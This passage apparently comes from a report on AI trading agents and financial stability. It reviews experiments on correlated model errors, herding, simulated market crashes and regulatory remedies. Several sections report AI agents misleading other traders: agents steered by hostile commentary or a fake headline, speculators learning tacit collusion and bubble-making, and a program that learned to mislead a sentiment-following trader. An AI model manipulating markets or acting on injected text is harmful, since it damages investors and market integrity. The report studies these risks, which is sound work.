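The researchers tested two kinds of agent. One kind, the Q-learning agent, starts with no knowledge of the game and learns by trial and error. It keeps a score for leaving and a score for staying at each level of θ. It usually takes the action with the higher score but sometimes experiments, especially early in training. After each round, the score of the chosen action becomes 90% of its old value plus 10% of the latest payoff. These agents trained for 500,000 rounds.

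The language-model agents had no training rounds. The researchers sent R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 30 separate requests, each with the same description of the game and its payoffs. For each request, the model reasoned through the game and gave one decision.

Both kinds of agent left very weak funds and stayed in strong ones. In the middle range, the Q-learning agents all left below a certain level of θ and all stayed above it. The R1 agents split, because some expected the others to leave and some expected them to stay. They had all received the same text, and the researchers had set the model's randomness to the minimum. Agents that share a model can therefore decide differently when a problem has two reasonable answers.

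Anand and colleagues then added default risk, so that the fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff did not change, so an investor who cared only about averages would make the same choice as before. The R1 agents did make the same choice, but the Q-learning agents started to leave even strong funds.

The researchers call this the hot stove effect, because a person who has been burned once avoids the stove. Suppose θ is 0.7 and an agent's score for staying is 1.4. One default cuts the score to 1.26, and four in a row cut it to 0.92, below the payoff of 1 for leaving. From then on the agent stays only when it experiments, so it rarely has the good experiences that would correct the score. Four defaults in a row have a probability of less than 1%, but 500,000 rounds give them many chances to occur. Each agent that leaves also lowers the payoff for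 the rest.

The R1 agents became easier to predict when each received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ instead of the exact value. They formed similar expectations about one another, and each left if its reading was below roughly the level that theory predicts and stayed if it was above. A regulator should therefore not assume that giving agents different data will make them follow different rules. The language-model results come from a single model, though, and others may form different expectations.

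### Forecasters whose predictions move the price

Agents can also influence one another through prices. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) repeated an experiment in which six players predict a market's next price in each of 50 rounds and earn more money for more accurate forecasts. The players see past prices but not each other's forecasts, and the price depends mainly on their average forecast.

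The researchers used two kinds of market. In a speculative market, as for shares, expecting a high price leads people to buy and so raises the price:

Price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + a small random amount

In a crop market, farmers who expect a high price grow more, which lowers the price:

Price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + a small random amount

Both markets are in balance at a price of 60. If the average forecast is 70, the price will be about 69.5 in the speculative market, which makes the mistaken forecast look accurate, and about 50.5 in the crop market, which shows that it was wrong.

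The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. Like people, both models extrapolated price trends in the speculative market but not in the crop market. The agents' strategies varied less than the human players' strategies.

Prices depended heavily on the choice of model. In the speculative market, GPT-3.5 agents produced bubbles that took much longer to reverse than those among people, while GPT-4 agents quickly settled at a price slightly above 60. When GPT-4 agents could recall their reasoning from only the previous round, prices did not settle in either market, but with three rounds of memory they did.

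In one experiment with GPT-3.5 agents, a price bubble stopped growing when an agent cut its forecast by 2.5, even though it wrote that it expected prices to rise further. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the model's output. An agent's explanation may therefore be a poor guide to its actions, and some randomness may help break a trend that all the agents are following.

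These agents followed trends, whereas Hansen and Lee's ignored them, probably because the tasks differed. Hansen and Lee's agents traded an asset with a fixed final value, which they could estimate from their signal. The forecasting agents earned money by predicting the next price, and the trend helps with that in a speculative market. A fund that rewards its agent for short-term gains may be giving it a task closer to forecasting.

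### Separate models that make the same mistakes

Firms could reduce common errors by using different models, but only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. It looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because any two accurate models will agree on the right answers.

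When both models in a pair answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may reflect wrong answers that people would also be likely to choose.

Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company and when they were more accurate, even if they came from different companies. On the first set of questions, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a typical step up in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Competition to use the best model could therefore make firms' errors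 more alike even if they choose different suppliers.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that similar agents add little extra information. Ten agents in a market bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. When all ten used the same small Llama model, the average correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70. By the formula for the effective number of decision-makers, the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Increasing the group to 40 agents barely changed this. The correlation between different models was lower, at 0.40, which would make ten agents worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

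Part of the correlation came from preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer raters prefer. In one family of models with 70 billion parameters, this step raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so a firm would have good reason to use the trained version.

Stress tests should not use the figure of 1.4 directly. The questions covered common misconceptions rather than finance, and hard questions would produce correlated errors among people too. Begin and colleagues also used much smaller models than the best ones of late 2026.

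Financial forecasts show a similar pattern. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* presents a test with 500 large US companies and about 2.1 million news articles.

In this 2026 paper, existing models predicted a gain in 69–76% of tasks, although only 51% of actual returns were positive. Further training reduced this bias toward predicting gains, so it isn't inherent to language models.

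*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which McClellan found that stock-price predictions from eight language models tended to move together. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports agreement among trading signals from models that had no contact with one another.

### How agents can ignore each other and still act together

AI agents can show little herding and still make highly correlated decisions, because herding means copying others, and agents that share a signal can respond alike without copying. Hansen and Lee gave each player in their game a separate signal, so the players' information varied by design.

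Suppose the asset is worth 100 and eight agents each follow the signal they receive. If the signals are independent, an average of 5.6 agents will want to buy and 2.4 will want to sell, and the chance that all eight want to sell is about 1 in 15,000. If all eight receive the same signal, that chance is 30%. An experimenter would record no herding in either case, because no agent ignores its signal.

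AI agents can also decide alike because they reason the same way. In one round of Hansen and Lee's game, every Claude 3.5 agent declined to trade on a blue signal at a price of 30. Each had independently used the shortcut that ignores earlier trades, and so valued the asset at exactly 30. Given those trades, the asset was worth about 16, so they should all have sold.

In real markets, agents have some private information, such as their clients' needs, but they also read much of the same news. Hansen and Lee's result suggests that agents may be less likely than people to join a rush just because others have. It gives little reason to think that they wouldn't make the same mistake when a misleading headline reaches all of them at once.

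### When agents do copy

Agents copy more readily in some settings than in others. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), researchers added false analyst ratings to the material that models used to judge shares. The models adopted the false rating about 30% of the time on average, with a range from 10% to 60%. Models may give more weight to an explicit recommendation from an apparent expert than to a list of anonymous trades.

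Genuine ratings influenced the models too. When the researchers removed analysts' explicit ratings from the reports, the models judged the shares much less accurately, which suggests they had relied on the analysts' conclusions. Following a good analyst can be sensible, but agents that all follow the same one will share that analyst's mistakes.

A cue less clear than a rating can also influence language models. *Unanimously Bullish* cites research in which models changed their public decisions after seeing ambiguous social signals. The low rate of herding in Hansen and Lee's game may therefore depend partly on how the game presented other players' trades.

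### How the test itself changes the answer

Small changes to a prompt can change a test's results. When Hansen and Lee used red for the good signal and green for the bad one, Claude 3.5 made the wrong choice every time, buying on bad news and selling on good. Claude 3.7 behaved much as it had before the colors were changed. A firm that moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 would have removed the fault, and a regulator relying on the older test would not know.

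Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers to the same prompt vary, can also make agents' errors less correlated. In Begin and colleagues' experiment, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62%. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear loss of accuracy.

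Averaging several answers from each model, as Ross and colleagues did with five per scenario, can also raise the measured correlation. Suppose two models' typical views have a correlation of 0.5, and half of the variation in any single answer is random. The correlation between single answers is then 0.25. Averaging five answers removes most of the randomness and raises the correlation to about 0.42.

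If each agent acts on one answer, 0.25 describes how closely any two agents match. If firms ask the model five times and act on the average, 0.42 is the better figure. Even at 0.25, 1,000 agents would count as only about four independent ones.

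## Simulated markets populated by AI agents

The experiments above, mostly short games, show how similarly AI agents decide. A simulated market runs for longer and lets the agents' orders move a share price, so researchers can see whether similar decisions steady the price or drive it away from the share's true value. Some researchers have a language model decide every trade, which is realistic but slow, so they run only a few simulations. Others program their agents with simple rules, which lets them simulate thousands of clients over many years, but they have to assume how the agents behave.

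### Do more capable models trade more alike?

Ross and colleagues first tested single decisions by giving seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they then removed the part of its trades that the gap explained. For example, if a model usually buys 20 shares when the price is $20 too low but buys 26 in one such scenario, the remainder is 6. If another model usually buys 15 but buys 20 in that scenario, its remainder is 5, so both bought more than the gap would predict.

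The researchers calculated the correlation between these remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs had higher correlations, much as Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Capability and whether the models came from the same company together accounted for 47% of the variation between pairs when the researchers measured capability by users' votes, and 58% when they used a test of knowledge and reasoning. Coming from the same company made no statistically significant difference.

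The evidence is thin because each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could shape the result. The two measures of capability also rank GPT-5.4-nano differently. It is second from the bottom on the knowledge test but third from the top in users' votes, in a list of eight models rather than seven.

The remainders aren't all mistakes, either. Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the price gap, so if two models both bought slightly more after favourable analyst reports, that shared response counts towards the correlation. Capable models may simply interpret the same scenario more consistently.

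### When agreement steadies the price

Ross and colleagues then built a market with a single share. Its true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 a third of the way through and drops to $90 after two thirds. In each of 100 rounds, every AI agent sees the recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. The other participants are a market maker and noise traders, who buy and sell at random. After each round, the price changes in proportion to the net orders:

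New price = old price + δ × (purchases − sales) / number of traders

A higher δ means that orders move the price more. Each simulation used one AI model, and the researchers ran every setting five times.

The pricing error, the average distance between the price and the true value, fell steadily with all three models as AI agents replaced noise traders. With only AI agents and the market maker left, the error was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable model but left the largest error because it traded most cautiously. It ordered about 1.15 shares for each dollar of mispricing, compared with 1.51 for Gemini.

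Agents running on one model can therefore make a market more accurate if their shared view is right. The test was fairly easy, though, because the AI agents received an estimate of the true value and the noise traders received nothing. A one-line program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would also have improved accuracy. Ross and colleagues add that peak instability rose even as the average error fell.

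### When every agent reads the same false commentary

In the next experiment, every agent also received eight market comments each round. The comments were mixed in the neutral version, but in the hostile version all eight claimed that the estimate of the share's true value was 25–30% too high.

Suppose the true value of a share has just risen to $120 and the price is still $100. An agent that trusts the $120 estimate buys, but one that believes the estimate is 25% too high values the share at $96 and sells, pushing the price further below the true value.

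With neutral commentary, AI agents made prices more accurate than noise traders alone did, and every order they placed pushed the price towards its true value. With false commentary, the pricing error grew with the share of AI agents, reaching five to seven times the noise-only level when all the traders were AI agents. Only 68% of Gemini's orders then pushed the price towards its true value, along with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of those from Sonnet, the most capable model.

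Adding more agents could not reduce the effect of the mistake, because they all read the same text. They also started with the same amounts of cash and shares, so they tended to run out of one or the other at the same time. Part of the synchronisation therefore came from how the researchers set up the market.

The figure of five to seven times comes from only three runs per setting, and the design made a large effect more likely. The commentary told agents to trade on the lower value, so they may have been following an instruction rather than being persuaded by a false argument. A firm could train or instruct its agent to treat news as information rather than as instructions. The market also had no well-informed investors who could profit by buying what the misled agents sold. The experiment is good evidence that shared information can reverse the effect of AI trading, but not of how large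 the reversal would be in a real market.

### A fake headline and 400 agents

A subtler falsehood can also mislead models. Wang and Saxena showed three newer models a single fake headline about a stock they held, and all three sold their whole position. They did the same after reading the fake press release that in 2000 cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that decide in this way into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived at almost the same time. In a separate test without fake news, 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a simulated crash, modelled on the one in 2010, from 9.2% to 17.3%.

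The fake headline did not trigger the trading pause that US exchanges use for large companies' shares in any of 300 runs. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the language model prevented the headline crash and the extra fall. Every simulated agent reacted in the same way and sold its whole position, so the results are close to a worst case. Real agents would hold different amounts, and some firms would check a headline before selling.

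### A model of client portfolios run by AI agents

Kohli programmed rule-following agents instead of using language models. In this simulation, each client has an agent that manages cash and a portfolio of 20 large US shares. Every trading day, the agent goes through four steps:

- It forms a view of each share. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part is specific to one provider, and part reflects the client's circumstances. The agent also expects recent returns to continue.
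- If the client starts a conversation that day, it updates its preferred portfolio. The chance of a conversation is 10% after a flat day in the market and 25% after a day with a typical move, and it keeps rising with the size of the move.
- It checks risk, whether or not the client has been in touch. Half the agents have a volatility target, and 30% have a rule that halves the client's holdings after a 15% loss from their peak.
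- It trades immediately if the holdings have drifted too far from the target.

For example, a client who normally keeps 60% of their portfolio in shares has a volatility target of 12% a year. If the portfolio's volatility rises to 16%, the agent cuts the client's shares to three-quarters (12/16) of the usual amount. Thousands of other agents measure the same rise with the same risk model and also sell.

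Kohli took the underlying share returns from real daily data for 1990–2022, cut them into blocks averaging 20 days, and shuffled the blocks. The blocks preserve some features of real markets, such as the tendency of shares to fall together under stress. The agents' trades then move prices according to the square-root law, and the effect fades over the following weeks.

Kohli took the market shares of AI providers from usage data and set the agents' trading activity close to that of ordinary households. Nobody knows how much money such agents will manage, so Kohli varied the agents' share of the market between 1% and 15%, with 5% as the baseline.

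The main result is the size of a bad-week fall, which is a five-day fall in the share index so large that the agents' own trades cause a bigger one only 1% of the time.

### Automatic rules mattered more than shared models

The bad-week fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Ordinary volatility barely changed, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15%, so a regulator who watched only volatility would probably miss the risk.

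Kohli compared the agents with a traditional automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The fall in a bad week was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the agents as with the adviser. At the 5% share, the estimate was 1.82 with a margin of error of ±0.79, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Concentration among AI providers did not increase the bad-week fall, which differed little whether agents' views were independent or all agents used the same provider. When agents traded more boldly on their views, the fall was smaller with one provider (1.44%) than with independent views (2.05%).

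This is because an agent that prefers one share to another buys the first and sells the second, which hardly affects the whole market, whereas a risk rule makes agents sell all 20 shares at once.

Shared views can even reduce the effect of this selling on prices if price impact follows the square-root law. Suppose trades based on those views have left one share with 4 units of extra selling and another with 4 units of extra buying, so that the first price is 2 points too low and the second 2 points too high. Risk rules then force agents to sell 1 unit of each. The first price moves to √5, or 2.24, points too low and the second to √3, or 1.73, points too high, so the average price drops by about 0.25 points. Without the earlier trades, the same sales would have lowered both prices by a full point.

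When Kohli instead assumed constant price impact, which fits the 1987 crash much better, this cushioning largely disappeared, but concentration still did not make the bad-week fall larger.

The result depends more on the assumption that the agents' shared views are mostly about which shares to prefer. If every model began to forecast poor returns on shares in general, the agents would sell across the whole market even without a risk rule. In the forecasting experiments above, language models did seem to lean the same way on shares as a group. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 AI investors in which optimism spread and produced self-fulfilling bubbles.

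Shared views also make individual stocks less stable in Kohli's model. When agents traded more boldly on their views, the index's fall in a bad week stayed at about 1.9%, but the largest five-day moves the agents caused in individual stocks grew from 3.9% to 4.9%.

### How far one provider's failure spreads

Concentration matters much more when one provider has a problem. Kohli made agents too pessimistic for five days, as false news or a corrupted data feed might, and measured how far the index fell compared with an identical market without the error.

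| Agents affected | Fall in the index |
|---|---|
| All agents, with provider shares based on consumer chatbot use | 1.22% |
| All agents, with ten equal providers | 1.28% |
| Users of the largest consumer provider (80% of agents) | 1.05% |
| Users of the largest business provider (40% of agents) | 0.67% |
| Users of one of ten equal providers (10% of agents) | 0.19% |

Splitting the market equally among ten providers reduced the damage from one provider's failure by more than 80%. It gave no protection when every provider received the same false information, the situation Ross and colleagues tested.

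### Replaying past crashes

Kohli also added AI agents to replays of real share prices from seven periods of market stress. The table gives the largest fall in the 20 shares when no agents were present, and how many percentage points the agents added to or removed from that fall.

| Episode | Fall without agents | Change with agents managing 5% | Change with agents managing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
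| 1998, Long-Term Capital Management | 25.3% | +1.7 | +2.5 |
| 2000–01, end of the dot-com boom | 26.3% | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| 2020, Covid-19 | 39.7% | +6.1 | +8.6 |
| 2022, falling market | 17.8% | −0.4 | −0.2 |

With agents managing 10% of the market, the 2020 fall would have been about 8.58 percentage points deeper, or roughly 48% instead of 40%. The agents did the most harm in fast crashes, when many risk rules took effect within days. In 2008, they sold early and bought back as volatility eased, before prices reached their lowest point, but their selling still pushed prices down by up to 6% along the way.

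The 2020 figure is probably too high for a market in which AI agents replaced existing managers, because the simulation adds the agents' selling to real prices that already reflected sales by funds with volatility targets. Kohli cites an estimate that up to $2 trillion was under some form of volatility management. Each result is also an average of only three runs.

### An index of fragility

A regulator can't see the views or risk settings inside every agent. Kohli therefore designed a fragility index that needs only the agents' combined trades, public share prices and an estimate of price impact:

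Fragility index = 10,000 × *Y* × σ × √*s* / (1 − κ)

*Y* measures how strongly trades move prices, and σ is the daily volatility of the share index. *s* is the standard deviation of the agents' daily net trades, as a fraction of normal trading volume. κ is the loop gain from the theory above. A regulator would estimate it by multiplying how much the agents sell after a price fall by how much such sales lower the price.

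Suppose *Y* is 1, volatility is 1% a day, the agents' net trades typically equal 4% of daily volume and the loop gain is 0.2. The index is 10,000 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 25. If volatility doubled and nothing else changed, the index would double to 50.

To test the index, Kohli simulated five years of trading in each of 240 markets, which varied widely in their number of providers, risk rules and trading conditions. Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each run and used it to predict the bad-week fall in the second half, fitting the relationship on 160 markets and checking it on the other 80. The table gives the R² for those 80 markets, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

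| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Fragility index without the loop gain | 0.56 |
| Size of the agents' combined trades | 0.35 |
| Share of the market that agents manage | 0.23 |
| Correlation of the agents' views | 0.12 |
| Correlation of the agents' trades | 0.01 |
| Concentration among AI providers | −0.01 |

The poor result for the correlation of trades matters because Gong proposes to use this correlation to measure synchronisation. Correlation doesn't measure the size of trades. Agents that all sell 0.1% of their shares on the same day are perfectly synchronised but harmless, while a less synchronised group making much larger trades could cause a crash. A regulator therefore needs to know how much the agents trade in total as well as how closely they move together.

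The loop gain added nothing to the forecast, probably because the square-root law kept it far from the tipping point in these markets.

An R² of 0.56 also leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. The typical forecast was off by 0.39 percentage points, nearly half the median fall of 0.87%. And because the artificial markets follow the same equations that inspired the index, the test does not show that the index would work in a real market. Kohli recommends re-estimating the link between the index and losses once real data on agents' trades exist.

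### Measuring combined trades without seeing each client's

Trading platforms can't freely share their clients' trades, but the index needs only a total. A method called secure aggregation lets platforms calculate that total without revealing their own figures. Suppose one platform's clients bought a net £300 million of shares and another's sold a net £100 million. The platforms agree on a secret number, say £5,000 million, which the first adds to its figure and the second subtracts. The regulator receives £5,300 million and −£5,100 million. It can learn little from either figure alone, but adding them gives the total of £200 million.

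A total can also reveal the effective number of decision-makers. Each platform divides every client's trade by the usual size of that client's trades, so that large accounts do not dominate, and the platforms add up the results. With *N* clients and a total of *S* each day:

*N*(effective) = *N*² / average of *S*²

If 1,000 clients trade independently, their purchases and sales mostly cancel out. *S* is then typically about 32 in either direction, and the effective number is about 1,000. If *S* is typically 500, the effective number is 1,000² / 500², or 4.

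The platforms also add random noise to the total so nobody can tell whether a particular client took part. At the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the noise typically changed the estimated effective number by 0.2% with 100,000 clients and by 0.002% with 10 million.

Noise causes more trouble when the total triggers an automatic limit on trading. With 100,000 clients and the strictest setting, false alarms triggered the limit on an additional 23% of days. With a million clients or more, the limit worked about as well as it did with exact data. A regulator might therefore have to combine data from several platforms.

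### Comparing remedies

Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated markets, with the same clients and underlying returns, so that only the remedy differed. The last column shows clients' risk-adjusted annual returns.

| Remedy | Change in the bad-week fall | Change in clients' risk-adjusted return, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Split clients equally among ten AI providers | 0% (±5) | 0.0 (±0.2) |
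| Make agents' views depend much more on the client | +6% (±3) | +0.4 (±0.1) |
| Add a lot of random noise to agents' views | +12% (±4) | −2.3 (±0.3) |
| Spread trades over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.4 (±0.1) |
| Vary the settings of risk rules between agents | −52% (±6) | 0.0 (±0.3) |
| Limit agents' total trades when they become too large | −35% (±4) | 0.0 (±0.2) |
| Combine slower trading, varied rules and the limit | −63% (±4) | +0.4 (±0.3) |

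Combining slower trading, varied risk rules and a participation limit cut the fall in a bad week by 63%. Splitting clients among ten providers made no measurable difference. Random noise made things worse because the agents traded far more, and clients paid for the extra trades.

The participation limit caps agents' trades at 10% of daily volume once their combined orders reach 20%. When used alone, it restricted trading on 14.6% of days. When combined with the other two measures, it restricted trading on only 0.7% of days because the agents' orders rarely became large enough to trigger it.

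The best remedy depends on the risk rule. In markets where every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings reduced the fall by 65%, while spreading trades over five days reduced it by only 19%. All the agents respond to the same jump in volatility, and trading slowly does not change that signal. In markets where every agent cut its holdings after a large loss, slower trading reduced the fall by 34%, and varying the settings made no clear difference. These agents sell a lot at once, so spreading out the sales limits the further losses that would make others sell.

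Kohli repeated the comparison under 14 other assumptions, including constant price impact, and the combination reduced the fall by 59–70% every time. Clients' returns rose in some of these tests and fell in others, and none of the changes was statistically clear. Within the model, the reduction in selling is therefore a more reliable result than the gain for clients.

### What Kohli's model leaves out

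The agents follow fixed rules, so the simulation cannot show whether a language model would sell faster in a panic or hold off because buyers were scarce. The portfolios contain only 20 large US shares, which are among the easiest assets to sell. Bonds and smaller companies' shares could fall further after similar sales.

The estimates also vary between runs. With the same main settings and agents managing 5% of the market, the bad-week fall was 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another. When Kohli let price impact rise as much as threefold in stressed markets, one of three simulated markets collapsed because the agents' selling pushed prices down without limit. With the combined remedy, all three stayed stable. Kohli's finding that cascades limit themselves therefore depends on other investors continuing to buy.

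Those other investors appear only as a formula that turns trades into price changes. The simulation therefore leaves out investors who would soften a fall by buying shares the agents had made cheap, as well as those who would deepen it by selling ahead of the agents.

### Speculators that learn to hold back

In other simulations, traders do consider one another's behavior when they plan. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies speculators who know a share's true value and use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described above, to decide how much to trade.

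Speculators earn more as a group if they trade less. Suppose two of them know that a share is worth $10 more than its price. If each buys 71 shares, they push the price up by $6.67 and make about $236 each. If each buys only 53, the price rises by $5 and they make about $265 each. But either could make about $298 by cheating and buying 80 while the other still bought 53. Human traders would normally need an agreement to resist that temptation.

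The programs learned to hold back without communicating, for different reasons in different markets. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, the programs learned that cheating moved the price and made their rivals trade aggressively in return. In noisy markets, they stopped placing large orders after some unlucky losses, which resembles the hot stove effect that led Q-learning agents to leave sound funds. Dou and colleagues call the first cause "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices contained less information and the market was less liquid. In the two-trader example, holding back means the price moves only half the distance to the true value instead of two-thirds.

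All the speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues say made collusion easier but was not strictly necessary. They describe the work as a proof of concept, so it does not estimate how common collusion would be.

The term "collusion" is also disputed. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that it means a secret agreement, and these programs had none.

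Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether the programs were punishing cheats. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for one period, and compared its rival's next moves in the two versions. The Q-learning traders had reduced their trading 86% of the way from the competitive level to that of a cartel, yet the rival did not react and cheating was profitable. Tran and Yu attribute the reduced trading to the learning bias. Their basic market has none of the news-insensitive investors that Dou and colleagues say punishment requires, so the result supports the "artificial stupidity" explanation without ruling out the punishment explanation. GPT-5.5, a language model that had no training in the game, traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

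A regulator needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. Better training could correct a learning bias, but it might make traders better at punishing one another.

### Speculators that exploit trend-followers

Speculators that hold back make market prices less accurate but do not cause a crash, while speculators that plan ahead can do more damage. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes Goldstein's second study with Dou and Ji, which adds planning to the learning programs and puts them in a market with trend-followers, investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

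Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110. The speculators buy so heavily that the price reaches $115, and trend-followers push it to $120. The speculators then sell to the trend-followers, who lose money when the price drops back to $110. The speculators can also do the reverse, driving a price too low and buying from people who sell in response.

This is harder to coordinate than trading less. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains that each speculator has an incentive to abandon the plan once a large bubble has formed. If no large bubble forms, whoever failed to cooperate is difficult to punish. The programs still learned to coordinate through a series of price triggers, without communicating. When trend-following was strong, they created bubbles and made the market much more fragile.

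Goldstein considers such experiments more reliable than laboratory studies of people, because an algorithm cannot distinguish a simulated market from a real one. That removes one source of error, but the outcome still depends on how closely the simulated market resembles a real one. The most important factors here are how much money is in trend-following strategies and how much is available to trade against a bubble.

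AI agents may also manipulate markets by spreading misleading information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites an experiment in which a learning program controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. The program learned to mislead a trader that followed online sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

The agents in Kohli's model would be natural targets for these speculators because their risk rules make them sell after prices fall and volatility rises. A speculator that could predict those sales might sell first and buy back more cheaply, as some traders did to the portfolio insurers in 1987. Varying the agents' risk settings would make the sales harder to predict, but spreading the sales over five days could give speculators more time to trade ahead of them. Kohli's comparison of remedies does not include that drawback.

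## What regulators can see of AI agents in use today

Simulations require assumptions about how much money AI agents manage and how freely they trade. Surveys suggest that few firms have so far let agents trade on their own. Regulators also hold detailed trading records, but it is much easier to tell from these that firms sold together than why they did.

### How much autonomy British firms allow

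The most detailed recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA and published in October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 completed the full survey, which included questions about agents. Of the 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

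| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act on their own but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The 2% in the last row is about two firms. That category is narrower than "AI agent" as this report uses the term, because an agent that follows preset rules may also act without anyone approving each step. If the second and third rows count too, between 46% and 70% of the firms have such agents, depending on how much the groups overlap.

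The most common types of these agents help with coding and office work, and most of the agents have no role in markets or lending. Sixteen percent of firms used agents for automated messages to customers. No more than 9%, or about nine firms, used them or planned to within a year for tasks such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

The survey counts a small broker and a global bank equally, so 9% of firms could account for much more or much less than 9% of trading. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that some very large firms, including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, do not let AI decide trades, which suggests that the 9% account for a small share of trading.

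### What AI does inside trading systems

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, asked its members how they use AI. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (February 2026) reports that AI is usually used in small modules of larger systems. For example, a bank may have a conventional program that splits a client's order into pieces over the day and uses AI forecasts of prices and trading volume to decide when to send each piece.

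In other systems, AI chooses the exchange for an order or how to split it. The members did not describe any trading system as fully autonomous, and FMSB understands that firms do not currently use generative AI, which includes language models, to trade directly. Separate controls check orders before they reach the market and block those that are too large or too far from the current price.

This evidence comes from discussions with firms that have an interest in reassuring regulators, and FMSB did not count how many used each method. Human supervision may also mean that a trader watches a system that sends thousands of orders an hour and steps in only when something looks wrong, rather than approving each order.

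AI that only makes forecasts can still synchronise trading. Suppose ten banks buy the same forecast of trading volume, which puts a fifth of the day's trading in the last half hour. If all their programs follow it, each leaves a fifth of its order until then. A survey of autonomous agents would not include any of these programs.

### Why surveys disagree

In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with the 2% in the British survey that reported broad autonomy. Both figures could be right if the alliance counted agents that can take only a few limited actions as autonomous.

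The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* defines agents by what they can do, including planning, using tools and reasoning in repeated steps. This definition could cover a system that only recommends trades and might exclude a simple program that trades without approval. Of the 352 financial firms the report surveyed worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026, 23% had deployed agents and another 29% were running pilots.

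The mix of firms in the Cambridge survey may also have raised its adoption figures. More than half were fintechs, newer companies built around financial technology, and 57% of these had reached at least the pilot stage, compared with 45% of traditional institutions. Firms chose whether to take part, so those keen on AI may be overrepresented.

Many more firms also use AI for a given task than use agents for it. In the Cambridge survey, 54% of firms were piloting or using some form of AI for credit risk, and about 40% for trading and portfolio analysis. These figures include prediction models that never act on their own.

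The British surveys give a figure of 2% for autonomous AI in both 2024 and 2026, but they measure different things. In 2024, 2% of AI use cases made decisions fully autonomously, according to The Stack. The 2026 figure is a share of firms. If every firm had 50 AI systems and one of them was autonomous, the first measure would be 2% and the second 100%, so the matching figures do not show that autonomy stayed the same.

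In November 2026, the European Central Bank published a wider study of AI adoption, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026). EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) says the study warns against comparing AI surveys directly, because their definitions, questions and samples differ.

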